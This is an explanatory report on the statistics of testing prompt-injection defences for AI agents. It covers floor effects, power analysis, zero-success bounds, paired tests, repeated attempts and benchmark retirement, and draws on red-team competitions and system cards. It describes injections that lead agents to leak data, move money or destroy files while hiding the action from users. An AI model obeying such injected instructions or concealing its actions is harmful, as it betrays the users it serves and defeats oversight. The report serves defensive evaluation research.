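# Measuring what a defence adds when undefended AI models already resist most test attacks

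## What does it mean for a defence to add protection?

Companies that build products on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, usually add their own defences, such as a standing instruction, a filter on what the model reads, or a check on what it does. Testers judge a defence by attacking the system and counting how often the attacks succeed. But that count measures the whole system, so if the model already resists the attacks, the count will be low with or without the defence.

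*AutoDojo* (2026), by Ma, Li and colleagues, is a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a bank account on a user's behalf. It tests ten published defences on each of five models, using the same hand-written attack text throughout, planted where the agent will read it while working. The 389 test cases pair users' tasks with attackers' goals in banking, travel and workplace chat. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, the attack succeeded in only one case (0.3%). A defence on that model would therefore have a near-zero score even if it did nothing, and seven of the ten recorded 0.0%.

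### Attacks, and where defences act

The attack in those 389 cases was a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, and meant to make the model act against its user. David C dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers put their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, and current models enforce no security boundary between the two.

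In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the model's developer trained it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections in the same way. It adds that jailbreaks mostly produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections harm particular users by leaking their data or deleting their files.

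The usual measure for both kinds of attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. AutoDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent carries out the planted task. In jailbreak tests, a person or another model reads the answer and judges whether the attack succeeded. Some testers count each attempt separately, while others count a whole scenario as lost if any attempt in it succeeds. The baseline is the attack success rate of the undefended model, meaning the model as trained, without the defence under test. The term "undefended" can mislead, because the model may have learned to ignore injections during training.

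Defences differ in where they act. Some are part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. In Ma and colleagues' setup, spotlighting wraps everything a tool returns in markers and tells the model never to follow instructions between them. Input filters work on the text before it reaches the model. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that, in AutoDojo, score each sentence of a tool's output and delete the suspicious ones.

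A classifier can also check the model's answers or proposed actions. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the user's request cannot have caused it, so MELON flags an injection.

The remaining family of defences limits what an agent may do and does not need to recognise an attack. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, while a second model reads the untrusted data but cannot call any tool. Every tool call must satisfy a policy about where its arguments came from.

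### Defence value as a difference

Medicine has long measured a treatment's effect by comparing treated patients with a control group. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US drug regulator, states that the major purpose of control groups is to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from outcomes with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease. The control group shows what would have happened without the treatment. For a defence, the control is the same model under the same attack with the defence switched off.

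Write B for the baseline and D for the attack success rate with the defence on. For a stated attacker and a stated model, the defence value is

V = B − D

Since D cannot fall below zero, V cannot exceed B. On Haiku, then, any defence could gain at most 0.3 percentage points against AutoDojo's fixed attack. The relative reduction, R = (B − D) / B, can reach 100% even with a baseline this small, but here a fall from 0.3% to zero would be a change in only one case out of 389. When B is zero, R is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

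The same defences on another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, show how much the bound can hide. These are the success rates that Ma and colleagues measured for the fixed attack:

| Defence installed | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.6% | 0.3% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 0.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard has a defence value of 58.6 points and PromptGuard has 4.4, but on Haiku the two are indistinguishable. ProtectAI, by contrast, has a negative value on Haiku, where about eleven attacks succeeded with it, compared with one against the undefended model. The filter may have deleted sentences that would have made the planted text look suspicious to the model, though the totals alone are not enough to confirm this. DRIFT and CaMeL, which are not in the table, both had an attack success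 rate of 0.3% on Haiku, the same as the undefended model. However, the one successful attack was in the travel tasks instead of the workplace-chat tasks, and at rates this low the number of attacks limits what a tester can detect.

Subtracting D from B makes sense only if the two arms measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and what resources and information the attacker has. They point out that no competent medical study would compare three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, but they find that such comparisons are common in AI testing. A tester who allows ten tries per scenario with the defence off and one with it on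 makes the same mistake and overstates what the defence adds. In a matched comparison, the attacker gets the same effort and the same freedom to adapt in both arms.

A defence's measured benefit can change even when the attack is fixed. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much of a system's refusal comes from its guardrail, held the attack, the prompts, the defence and the judge constant. The defence showed a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot.

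### Two filters, both at zero

Suppose a tester sends 300 injections to a model that resists all 300 unaided. Filter P rejects every input that contains an injection, and filter N passes everything through. The attacker scores 0 out of 300 with either filter installed, because P stops every injection from reaching the model and the model resists every injection that N lets through. For both filters, V is zero and R is undefined.

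The notation in *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a better filter could not have changed this. *BASIS* distinguishes between an injection being present and an injection breaching the model, which means that the model follows it. The success rate after filtering is the number of breaching attacks the filter lets through, divided by the number of all attacks. If no attack in the set would breach the model, that rate is zero for every possible filter, including one that decides at random.

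Qin and colleagues also measure the share of non-breaching attacks that a filter rejects anyway. This does separate P (100%) from N (0%), but it measures lost usefulness rather than protection. When a filter rejects an email containing an injection, it may also block an invoice that the user wanted paid. Without the filter, the model would have dealt with the invoice and ignored the injection. On these 300 attacks, the perfect filter P is, if anything, worse than N.

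Suppose the tester now finds 300 better attacks, 90 of which get past the bare model. With both filters unchanged, P still scores zero and N scores 90, so P's defence value is 30 percentage points and N's is zero.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when nobody in either arm of a trial suffers a given side effect. In *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found 223 systematic reviews that had encountered such studies, and 170 of them left the studies out. Standard methods treat these studies as uninformative because the usual relative measures are undefined. Xu and colleagues think this is too hasty, since some statistical models can extract information from them. Their objection partly applies to testing defences. Two scores of 0 out of 300 are fair evidence that this attacker seldom beats this model, with or without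 the filter, but they are almost no evidence about the filter's effect.

### Three explanations of a zero

One possibility is that the defence is redundant because the model would withstand anything the filter stops. Qin and colleagues start from the observation that many modern models with well-written instructions resist most injections, so a detector often refuses inputs the model could have handled. *ACEA* (2026), an arena that sets attacking AI systems against defended ones, offers some support. Under the same weakest defence, the attacker's success rate was 0.700 (21 of 30 rounds) against one target model and 0.000 against another. Its success against the first model makes it less likely that the zeros came from a broken test, although the comparison is not perfectly matched because one of the targets faced the attacker in a different state. Still, resisting one attacker does not establish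 that the defence is redundant, since the model would have to withstand every attack that matters.

The attacks may also be too weak to show whether a defence adds protection. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a run of 94 prompts, collected from Reddit, code repositories, public datasets and research papers, against ten small models with no added defence. Six of the models failed on none of the 94, including the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The 1.7-billion-parameter version failed on 67. A filter could therefore have cut the smaller model's failure rate by up to 71.3 percentage points, but it had no failures to prevent on the larger one. The larger model probably has weaknesses that the 94 prompts, most of them already public, didn't find. If so, a filter tested on that model with these prompts would get the same score whether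 it was excellent or worthless.

The defence may also add a good deal of protection, but only against attacks that nobody tested. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares defences against attacks that reach an agent through the data its tools return and through the descriptions of what each tool is for. Repeating the user's request cut attack success through returned data from 18.1% to 10.4%, but gave no gain against attacks through tool descriptions, which succeeded 51.1% of the time before and 54.6% after. A stricter defence, which withholds tool descriptions from the agent, cut attack success to 0.0% on both routes, but also cut completed user tasks from 64.6% to 27.1%. Testing this stricter defence on returned data alone would have shown the 18.1-point reduction there and missed the 51.1-point reduction through tool descriptions.

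The opposite mismatch can also occur. *False Floors* (2026) describes safety layers that target hand-written injections in web pages. Those injections already fail against the two models in question, while the path by which agents load add-on skills stays open.

An operator would act differently in each case. If the filter is redundant, the operator can remove it so that it no longer blocks ordinary tasks by mistake. If the filter was tested with weak attacks, the operator needs a better test. If the filter guards a route that wasn't tested, removing it could be a serious error, and the operator couldn't tell this from a score of 0 out of 300.

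How much protection a defence appears to add depends heavily on whether the attacks can change. A static attack is fixed in advance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) notes that static templates take no account of the deployed defence, whereas an adaptive procedure observes the outcome of each attempt and rewrites the injection. Static sets are inexpensive to run and repeatable, but they become outdated. Nasr and colleagues note that the prompts in them worked against some earlier model at the time of publication, so they may not work against a later one. AutoDojo includes an adaptive attack, which raised the success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28.0% but reached only 1.8% on undefended Haiku, where a defence could plausibly be redundant.

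Psychologists call the general problem a floor effect, a loss of information that occurs when scores are already so low that an improvement cannot show. If preschool children take an intelligence test written for adults, most of them, quick and slow alike, will score near the bottom.

Such a test lacks what the FDA guidance calls "assay sensitivity", the ability of a trial to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. This does limited harm in a trial meant to show that a new drug beats a placebo, because the trial finds no difference and nobody concludes that the drug works. It is more dangerous in a trial meant to show that a new drug is as good as an established one, because the two drugs also look alike when neither has any effect. A vendor could run this second kind of trial on Haiku and correctly report that PromptGuard matched PIGuard at 0.0%, even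 though PromptGuard trails PIGuard by 54.2 points on GPT-4o-mini.

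## How many attacks does it take to tell two tiny rates apart?

In AutoDojo's fixed-attack test, one of 389 attacks succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Sending more attacks could help tell two such low rates apart, and a tester can calculate beforehand how many are needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation, called a power analysis, because it shows whether a tester can answer the question with a given test.

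Suppose n attacks go to the undefended model and another n to the defended one, each independent of the rest. As before, B is the baseline and D is the attack success rate with the defence on. A repeat of the whole test would give a slightly different gap between the two observed rates, through chance alone. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

√( [B(1 − B) + D(1 − D)] / n )

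By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). To meet both conditions, the true gap must be about 2.802 standard errors wide: 1.960 to reach the threshold for significance, and another 0.842 so that bad luck pulls the result back under the threshold only one time in five. Solving for n gives the attacks needed in each arm:

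n = 7.85 × [B(1 − B) + D(1 − D)] / (B − D)²

For a defence that halves the attack success rate, the formula gives these numbers:

| Baseline | Rate with the defence | Attacks per arm | Expected successes, defence off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 118 | 35 / 18 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 1,531 | 46 / 23 |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | 15,659 | 47 / 23 |

The evidence about a defence comes from the attacks that succeed, and the last column shows that the undefended arm needs a few dozen of them whatever the baseline. For small baselines, the formula reduces to roughly 47/B, so a model that is ten times as resistant needs ten times as many attacks. AutoDojo would have to be about forty times its present size to show that a filter halved Haiku's rate.

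### What a score of zero rules out

The usual 95% error bar around a rate p observed in n attacks is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If no attack succeeds, p is zero and the error bar has no width, as though the tester knew the rate exactly. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to this and other failures of the method in small tests. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual error bars when samples are large. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

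Their simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the problem is worse near zero. If Haiku's true rate were 0.3%, about 31% of runs with 389 attacks would contain no success, and each of those runs would give an estimate of 0% with no uncertainty. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, has the same defect because those runs contain only failures to draw from. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports such an interval, 0.0 to 0.0, and notes that the exact upper bound is 3.6%.

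A sounder method asks how high the true rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Drug-safety researchers call the approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples above 30 when a trial has recorded no case of a suspected side effect. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, which the formula does not measure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact version also works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

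The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has observed. Similarly, if none of 72 attacks succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as 4%, which is a higher limit than a handful of successes in several thousand attacks would give. The limit is higher because the test is smaller, and is not evidence that the model is weaker.

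### Ten tries at the same scenario

Testers often try each scenario several times, which makes it unclear what n should be. With 72 scenarios, ten tries each and no successes, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, but about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are independent.

Attempts on one scenario are rarely independent, since they share a user's task, an attacker's goal, a web page or inbox and often the planted text as well. A model that recognises an injection on the first try will probably recognise it on the next nine. Repeats do reveal how much the model's behaviour varies by chance in that scenario, but they reveal nothing about scenarios that the test leaves out. Miller's formula for the variance of an average score separates the two sources of uncertainty. With n questions and K answers to each, it is

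(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Raising K shrinks only the second term. Once that term is small, further repeats are almost worthless, while new questions still help.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts. At ρ = 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the limit is about 2.3%.

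*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on real evaluations of mathematics and programming, not attacks. One benchmark generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. When Qiu drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. A correction based on the design effect brought coverage close to 95% when the model had one attempt at each problem, but coverage fell as low as 76% when success meant solving a problem within 16 attempts.

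Qiu took ρ from separate pilot data because it cannot be estimated from a test concentrated on a few sources. A test with no successes is even less informative, since its outcomes are all the same and cannot be used to tell whether ρ is 0 or 1. The 4% figure is valid in either case because it is an upper bound on the scenario-level rate (the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds), and the average success rate per attempt cannot exceed that rate.

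Successful attacks can cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a computer-use test in which 0.39% of 2,800 attempts succeeded against one undefended configuration, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. AutoDojo has a related weakness, since its 389 cases share one attack text. An interval around Haiku's 0.3% might show how often that text succeeds across tasks, but not how often other texts would.

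### One success against none

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 2026, contains a comparison that shows how little two tiny rates can reveal. Anthropic's automated browser attacks had stopped working on its two previous models, so professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system in order to test it) looked for new injections that worked against one of them, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then ran these attacks on three models in 148 browser environments, with ten attempts in each and with its additional safeguards off and on. It counted an environment as lost if at least one attempt succeeded. The percentages in the card correspond to these counts:

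| Model | Environments lost, safeguards off | Environments lost, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 119 of 148 (80.41%) | 11 of 148 (7.43%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 of 148 (55.41%) | 6 of 148 (4.05%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 of 148 (0.68%) | 0 of 148 (0.00%) |

For Mythos Preview, the defence value is 0.68 percentage points and the relative reduction is 100%, but both figures depend on a single environment where an attack succeeded with the safeguards off. The exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 3.7% with the safeguards off and from zero to 2.5% with them on, so the second lies almost entirely within the first. The other methods that Bowyer and colleagues discuss put the upper end for the safeguarded arm at 2.4% or 2.5%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. If the safeguards did nothing, a single successful environment would still have a 50% chance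 of appearing in the arm without them.

The figures are equally compatible with very good safeguards. On the other two models, the same attacks succeeded over 90% less often when Anthropic turned the safeguards on, and the reduction could be as large on Mythos Preview. The test does give strong evidence about the model itself, since the attacks beat Sonnet 4.6 in 82 environments and Mythos Preview in one. However, Anthropic notes that the red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.6, so the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview.

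### Counting only the scenarios that changed

Both arms used the same environments, so the tester can compare each scenario's outcome with the defence off and on, which is more sensitive than comparing two totals. Scenarios where the attack succeeds in both arms, or fails in both, don't show which arm did better, so the analysis uses only those whose outcome differs. Of these, b is the number where the attack succeeds only with the defence off, and c is the number where it succeeds only with the defence on. If the defence makes no difference, each of these scenarios is as likely to be in b as in c, like the toss of a fair coin. The paired exact test, also called the exact McNemar test, computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in b + c tosses.

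Suppose attacks succeed in 30 of 100 scenarios without a defence and in 20 with it. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two arms as unrelated samples, gives a p-value of about 0.14, which is not significant. But if the 20 are all among the original 30, then 10 scenarios fall only without the defence (b = 10) and none fall only with it (c = 0). Ten fair coin tosses all land on the same side with a probability of about 0.002, so the paired test finds clear evidence of a benefit from the same totals.

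Pairing helps by removing the differences in difficulty between scenarios, which add noise to both totals. Miller shows that the gain depends on how far the same questions are hard in both arms. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. If different questions are hard in each arm, pairing may gain nothing. The totals of 30 and 20 could also come from 25 scenarios where the attack succeeds only without the defence and 15 where it succeeds only with it, and the paired test then gives a p-value of about 0.15. Testers therefore need to publish the outcome of each scenario in each arm, because the totals alone cannot distinguish these cases.

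Pairing does not make the comparison on Mythos Preview conclusive. The two arms differed in only one environment (b = 1, c = 0), which gives a two-sided p-value of 1. Five differing environments that all favour the defence give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six. Attacks succeeded in only one environment in the undefended arm, so even perfect safeguards could not have shown a significant benefit. At that baseline rate of 0.68%, a test would need nearly 900 environments for attacks to succeed in six on average. Showing that a defence halves the rate would take about 6,900 environments in each arm without pairing.

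### Success within k attempts

A low baseline rises if the attacker may try again. When every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

since (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all of them fail. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, illustrate how fast this grows: an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. They also observed the effect with no attack at all. Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, answered none of 50 harmful requests when they asked once. When they collected 100 answers to each unchanged request, an automated judge found a harmful answer to half of them.

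The formula fails when applied to an average over many scenarios. Imagine two scenarios, one in which every attack succeeds and one in which none does. The average success rate is 50% after one attempt and after 15, whereas the formula predicts more than 99.9% after 15. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a less extreme form of this pattern in real data, including jailbreaks of several leading models. The formula held for each prompt separately, but for most of the models the average across prompts rose much more slowly, because a few prompts with tiny success rates withstood very many attempts. Whenever p varies between scenarios, the average success rate within k attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

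Opus 5's results on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan fit this description. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which its developers selected because they worked across several models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds on the first attempt and within 15, to which the table adds the prediction from the formula:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15, measured | Within 15, if independent |
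|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Rounding does not explain the gap. If Opus 5's rate at one attempt were 0.15%, the lowest figure that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would still predict 2.2%.

The gap matters most when a tester tries to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. If every attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed in 33% of cases. But the two measured figures also fit a population in which attempts succeed 6% of the time in about 3.3% of cases and never in the rest, so the share of cases with a successful attack would level off at 3.3%. A beta distribution, which spreads success rates smoothly across cases, can match the same two figures and predicts about 7% at 200 attempts. A tester can't tell from the figures for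 1 and 15 attempts which of the last two predictions is better.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to far richer data, with up to 100 attempts on each harmful request. They then predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error below two percentage points, against about 12 for a simple baseline. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports less success with the same approach. In its data, attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and hardly ever for many others, a pattern that no single beta curve can represent. Such predictions need checking against held-out attempts before anyone relies on them.

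The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker after one attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. The ranking of defences could also reverse, so testers need to report the number of attempts (k) with each defence value.

Extra attempts are also an imperfect substitute for extra scenarios. Detecting a halving of Opus 5's rate at one attempt would take about 23,500 independent attacks per arm. At 15 attempts the rate is ten times higher, so about 2,300 scenarios per arm would be enough, but they would require nearly 35,000 attempts. The judge's mistakes also accumulate with each attempt, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing the best of many answers can amplify false positives. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 1,000 as a success, and its errors were independent,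 18% of scenarios would have at least one false success after 200 attempts. When the true rate is near zero, most of the recorded successes could be errors.

### Measuring events that a test never sees

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give, including answers it almost never produces. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities instead of counting successes, which lets them learn from attacks that fail. For each query in a test set, they compute the chance that the model would give a particular harmful answer. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest chances, so they look at how these highest chances grow as the number of queries increases.

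Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is coarse for detecting a halving, and a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. Still, running the method with a defence off and on would give a tester two small numbers to compare instead of two zeros. It would suit a protective system prompt, which shifts the model's probabilities, better than a filter that deletes the attack before the model reads it.

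*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the space of a model's internal activity for the regions that produce a rare event and estimates how much probability they contain. It describes its method as a diagnosis, not a defence.

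All of these methods need either access to the model's probabilities or internals, or a great many samples, so outside testers can seldom use them in full. They also assume, as the simplest error bar does, that future attacks will come from the same source as the test attacks. Jones and colleagues state that they did not study changes in the kind of query, and that real adversaries may adapt to the model. If 15,659 independent attacks all failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be near 0.02%, but only for attacks produced in the same way, not for a kind of attack that nobody had tried.

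## Why do undefended models resist fixed attack sets?

Fixed attack sets become outdated partly because developers can train new models to ignore the attacks in them, or similar ones. The success rate then falls because the new models do resist the old attacks. But nobody wrote those attacks to target the new models, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how often new attacks would succeed.

Some old attacks now work less well than the simpler ones they were meant to improve on. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, contains basic injections and enhanced versions of them. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran both on GPT-4o with no defence. The basic injections succeeded 8.3% of the time and the enhanced ones 3.8%. They think this is probably because the enhanced wording looks too malicious. In the same study, the attacks in AgentDojo, another 2024 benchmark,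 succeeded against GPT-4o 57.7% of the time, so the low rates on InjecAgent are due more to weak attacks than to a resistant model.

### The retirement of Agent Red Teaming

Agent Red Teaming (ART) is a prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Thousands of red-teamers attacked the models available at the time, and Gray Swan kept a subset of the attacks that had worked on several models. The benchmark covers 19 tool-use scenarios, with up to 100 attempts in each.

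Anthropic reported ART scores in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. When the models used extended thinking, a setting in which they reason at length before acting, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts in 21.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 6.0% against Opus 4.7 and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. Each of the 19 scenarios accounts for 5.3 percentage points, which is more than the 3.6-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic called the measurements noisy at such low rates and said both the attacks and the scenarios had become relatively simple for current systems.

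In June 2026, Anthropic announced in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that it would stop using ART as its main prompt-injection benchmark, and it confirmed the change in the Opus 5 card in July. Its models had scored near the best possible result for several releases, so ART could barely distinguish between them. Anthropic probably didn't train on the test itself, since it had said in the Opus 4.6 card that it had no access to ART's scenarios. The scores could reflect training on similar attacks or a broader improvement in resisting injections, and ART alone can't separate the two.

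The replacement is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, from the previous section. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use (where the model operates a screen as a person would). The attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Red-teamers competed to find attacks against leading models. The organisers then removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that worked on several of the target models.

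Selecting attacks that transfer between models makes sense for a benchmark that will still be used after the original models are replaced, because an attack that exploits a quirk of one model is of little use for testing another. But it also biases comparisons. The attacks were chosen partly because they beat the models in the competition, so those models will tend to score worse than models that were not in it. Anthropic therefore warned that the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were both in the competition, were not directly comparable with the rest. The set contains no attacks designed for the other models, so their scores will tend to overstate their robustness.

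The new benchmark covers more settings than ART and uses more recent attacks. But Gray Swan had also chosen ART's attacks for their ability to transfer between models, and they still became less effective over time. By July 2026, the new set's success rate against Opus 5 was already near zero, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in only 2.0% of cases.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

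The new benchmark grew out of an earlier public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models whose names were randomised. It had 41 scenarios, with 18 in tool use, 15 in coding and 8 in computer use. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters, so the results are baselines as this report uses the term.

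In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to provoke. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

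The paper reports 271,588 attempts after removing duplicates, which its abstract rounds to 272,000, but its introduction gives the total as "240K+". Participants submitted 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

By their measure, success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because real attackers know much less about the conversation. However, the rates are lower than they would otherwise be because every attempt that a participant chose not to submit counts as a failure, as does any harmful action that the agent openly reported.

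Even the model with the lowest rate was far from immune. Excluding four scenarios from a preliminary round, participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

General ability explains little of why some models resist attacks so much better than others. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a test of graduate-level science and found a weak correlation (r = −0.31) that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that the model family and its training matter more.

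Attacks succeeded 2.51% of the time in coding scenarios and 4.82% in tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which came from real transcripts of coding agents, may resemble what the models had seen in safety training. If so, some of the resistance comes from familiarity. The competition will add to that familiarity, because Gray Swan has given the developers the attacks on their own models to help them improve robustness.

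The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model worked widely, but those that had beaten a weak model seldom worked on a strong one. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while 0% of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

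The score on a fixed set therefore depends on which models its attacks came from. A tester who had collected attacks only from the Qwen model would have recorded a baseline of zero for Opus 4.5, although people had beaten Opus 4.5 in more than a third of the scenarios.

### One model, several baselines

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of how local a zero can be. Anthropic tested it with Shade, an automated attacking tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and training. These are the success rates without safeguards:

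| Setting and attacker | With extended thinking: 1 attempt / within 200 | Without: 1 attempt / within 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Graphical interface, original attacker | 0% / 0% | 0.29% / 7.14% |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | 17.8% / 78.6% | 20.0% / 85.7% |

The attacker gets 200 attempts at each goal, not 200 in total. The other models' 200-attempt scores in coding are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test has 40 goals. A model that resists the attacks on all 40 could still have a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

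Both the setting and the attacker changed between the 0% result in coding and the 78.6% result in the graphical interface. Anthropic used a stronger attacker for the graphical interface because Opus 4.5, with extended thinking, had already reached 0% against the original one. Opus 4.6 also reached 0% against the original, and the middle row of the table suggests that the change of attacker made most of the difference. The system card therefore does not support the tech news site VentureBeat's description of the results as the same attack in two settings. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test uses simplified scenarios and places the injections where the model will always find them.

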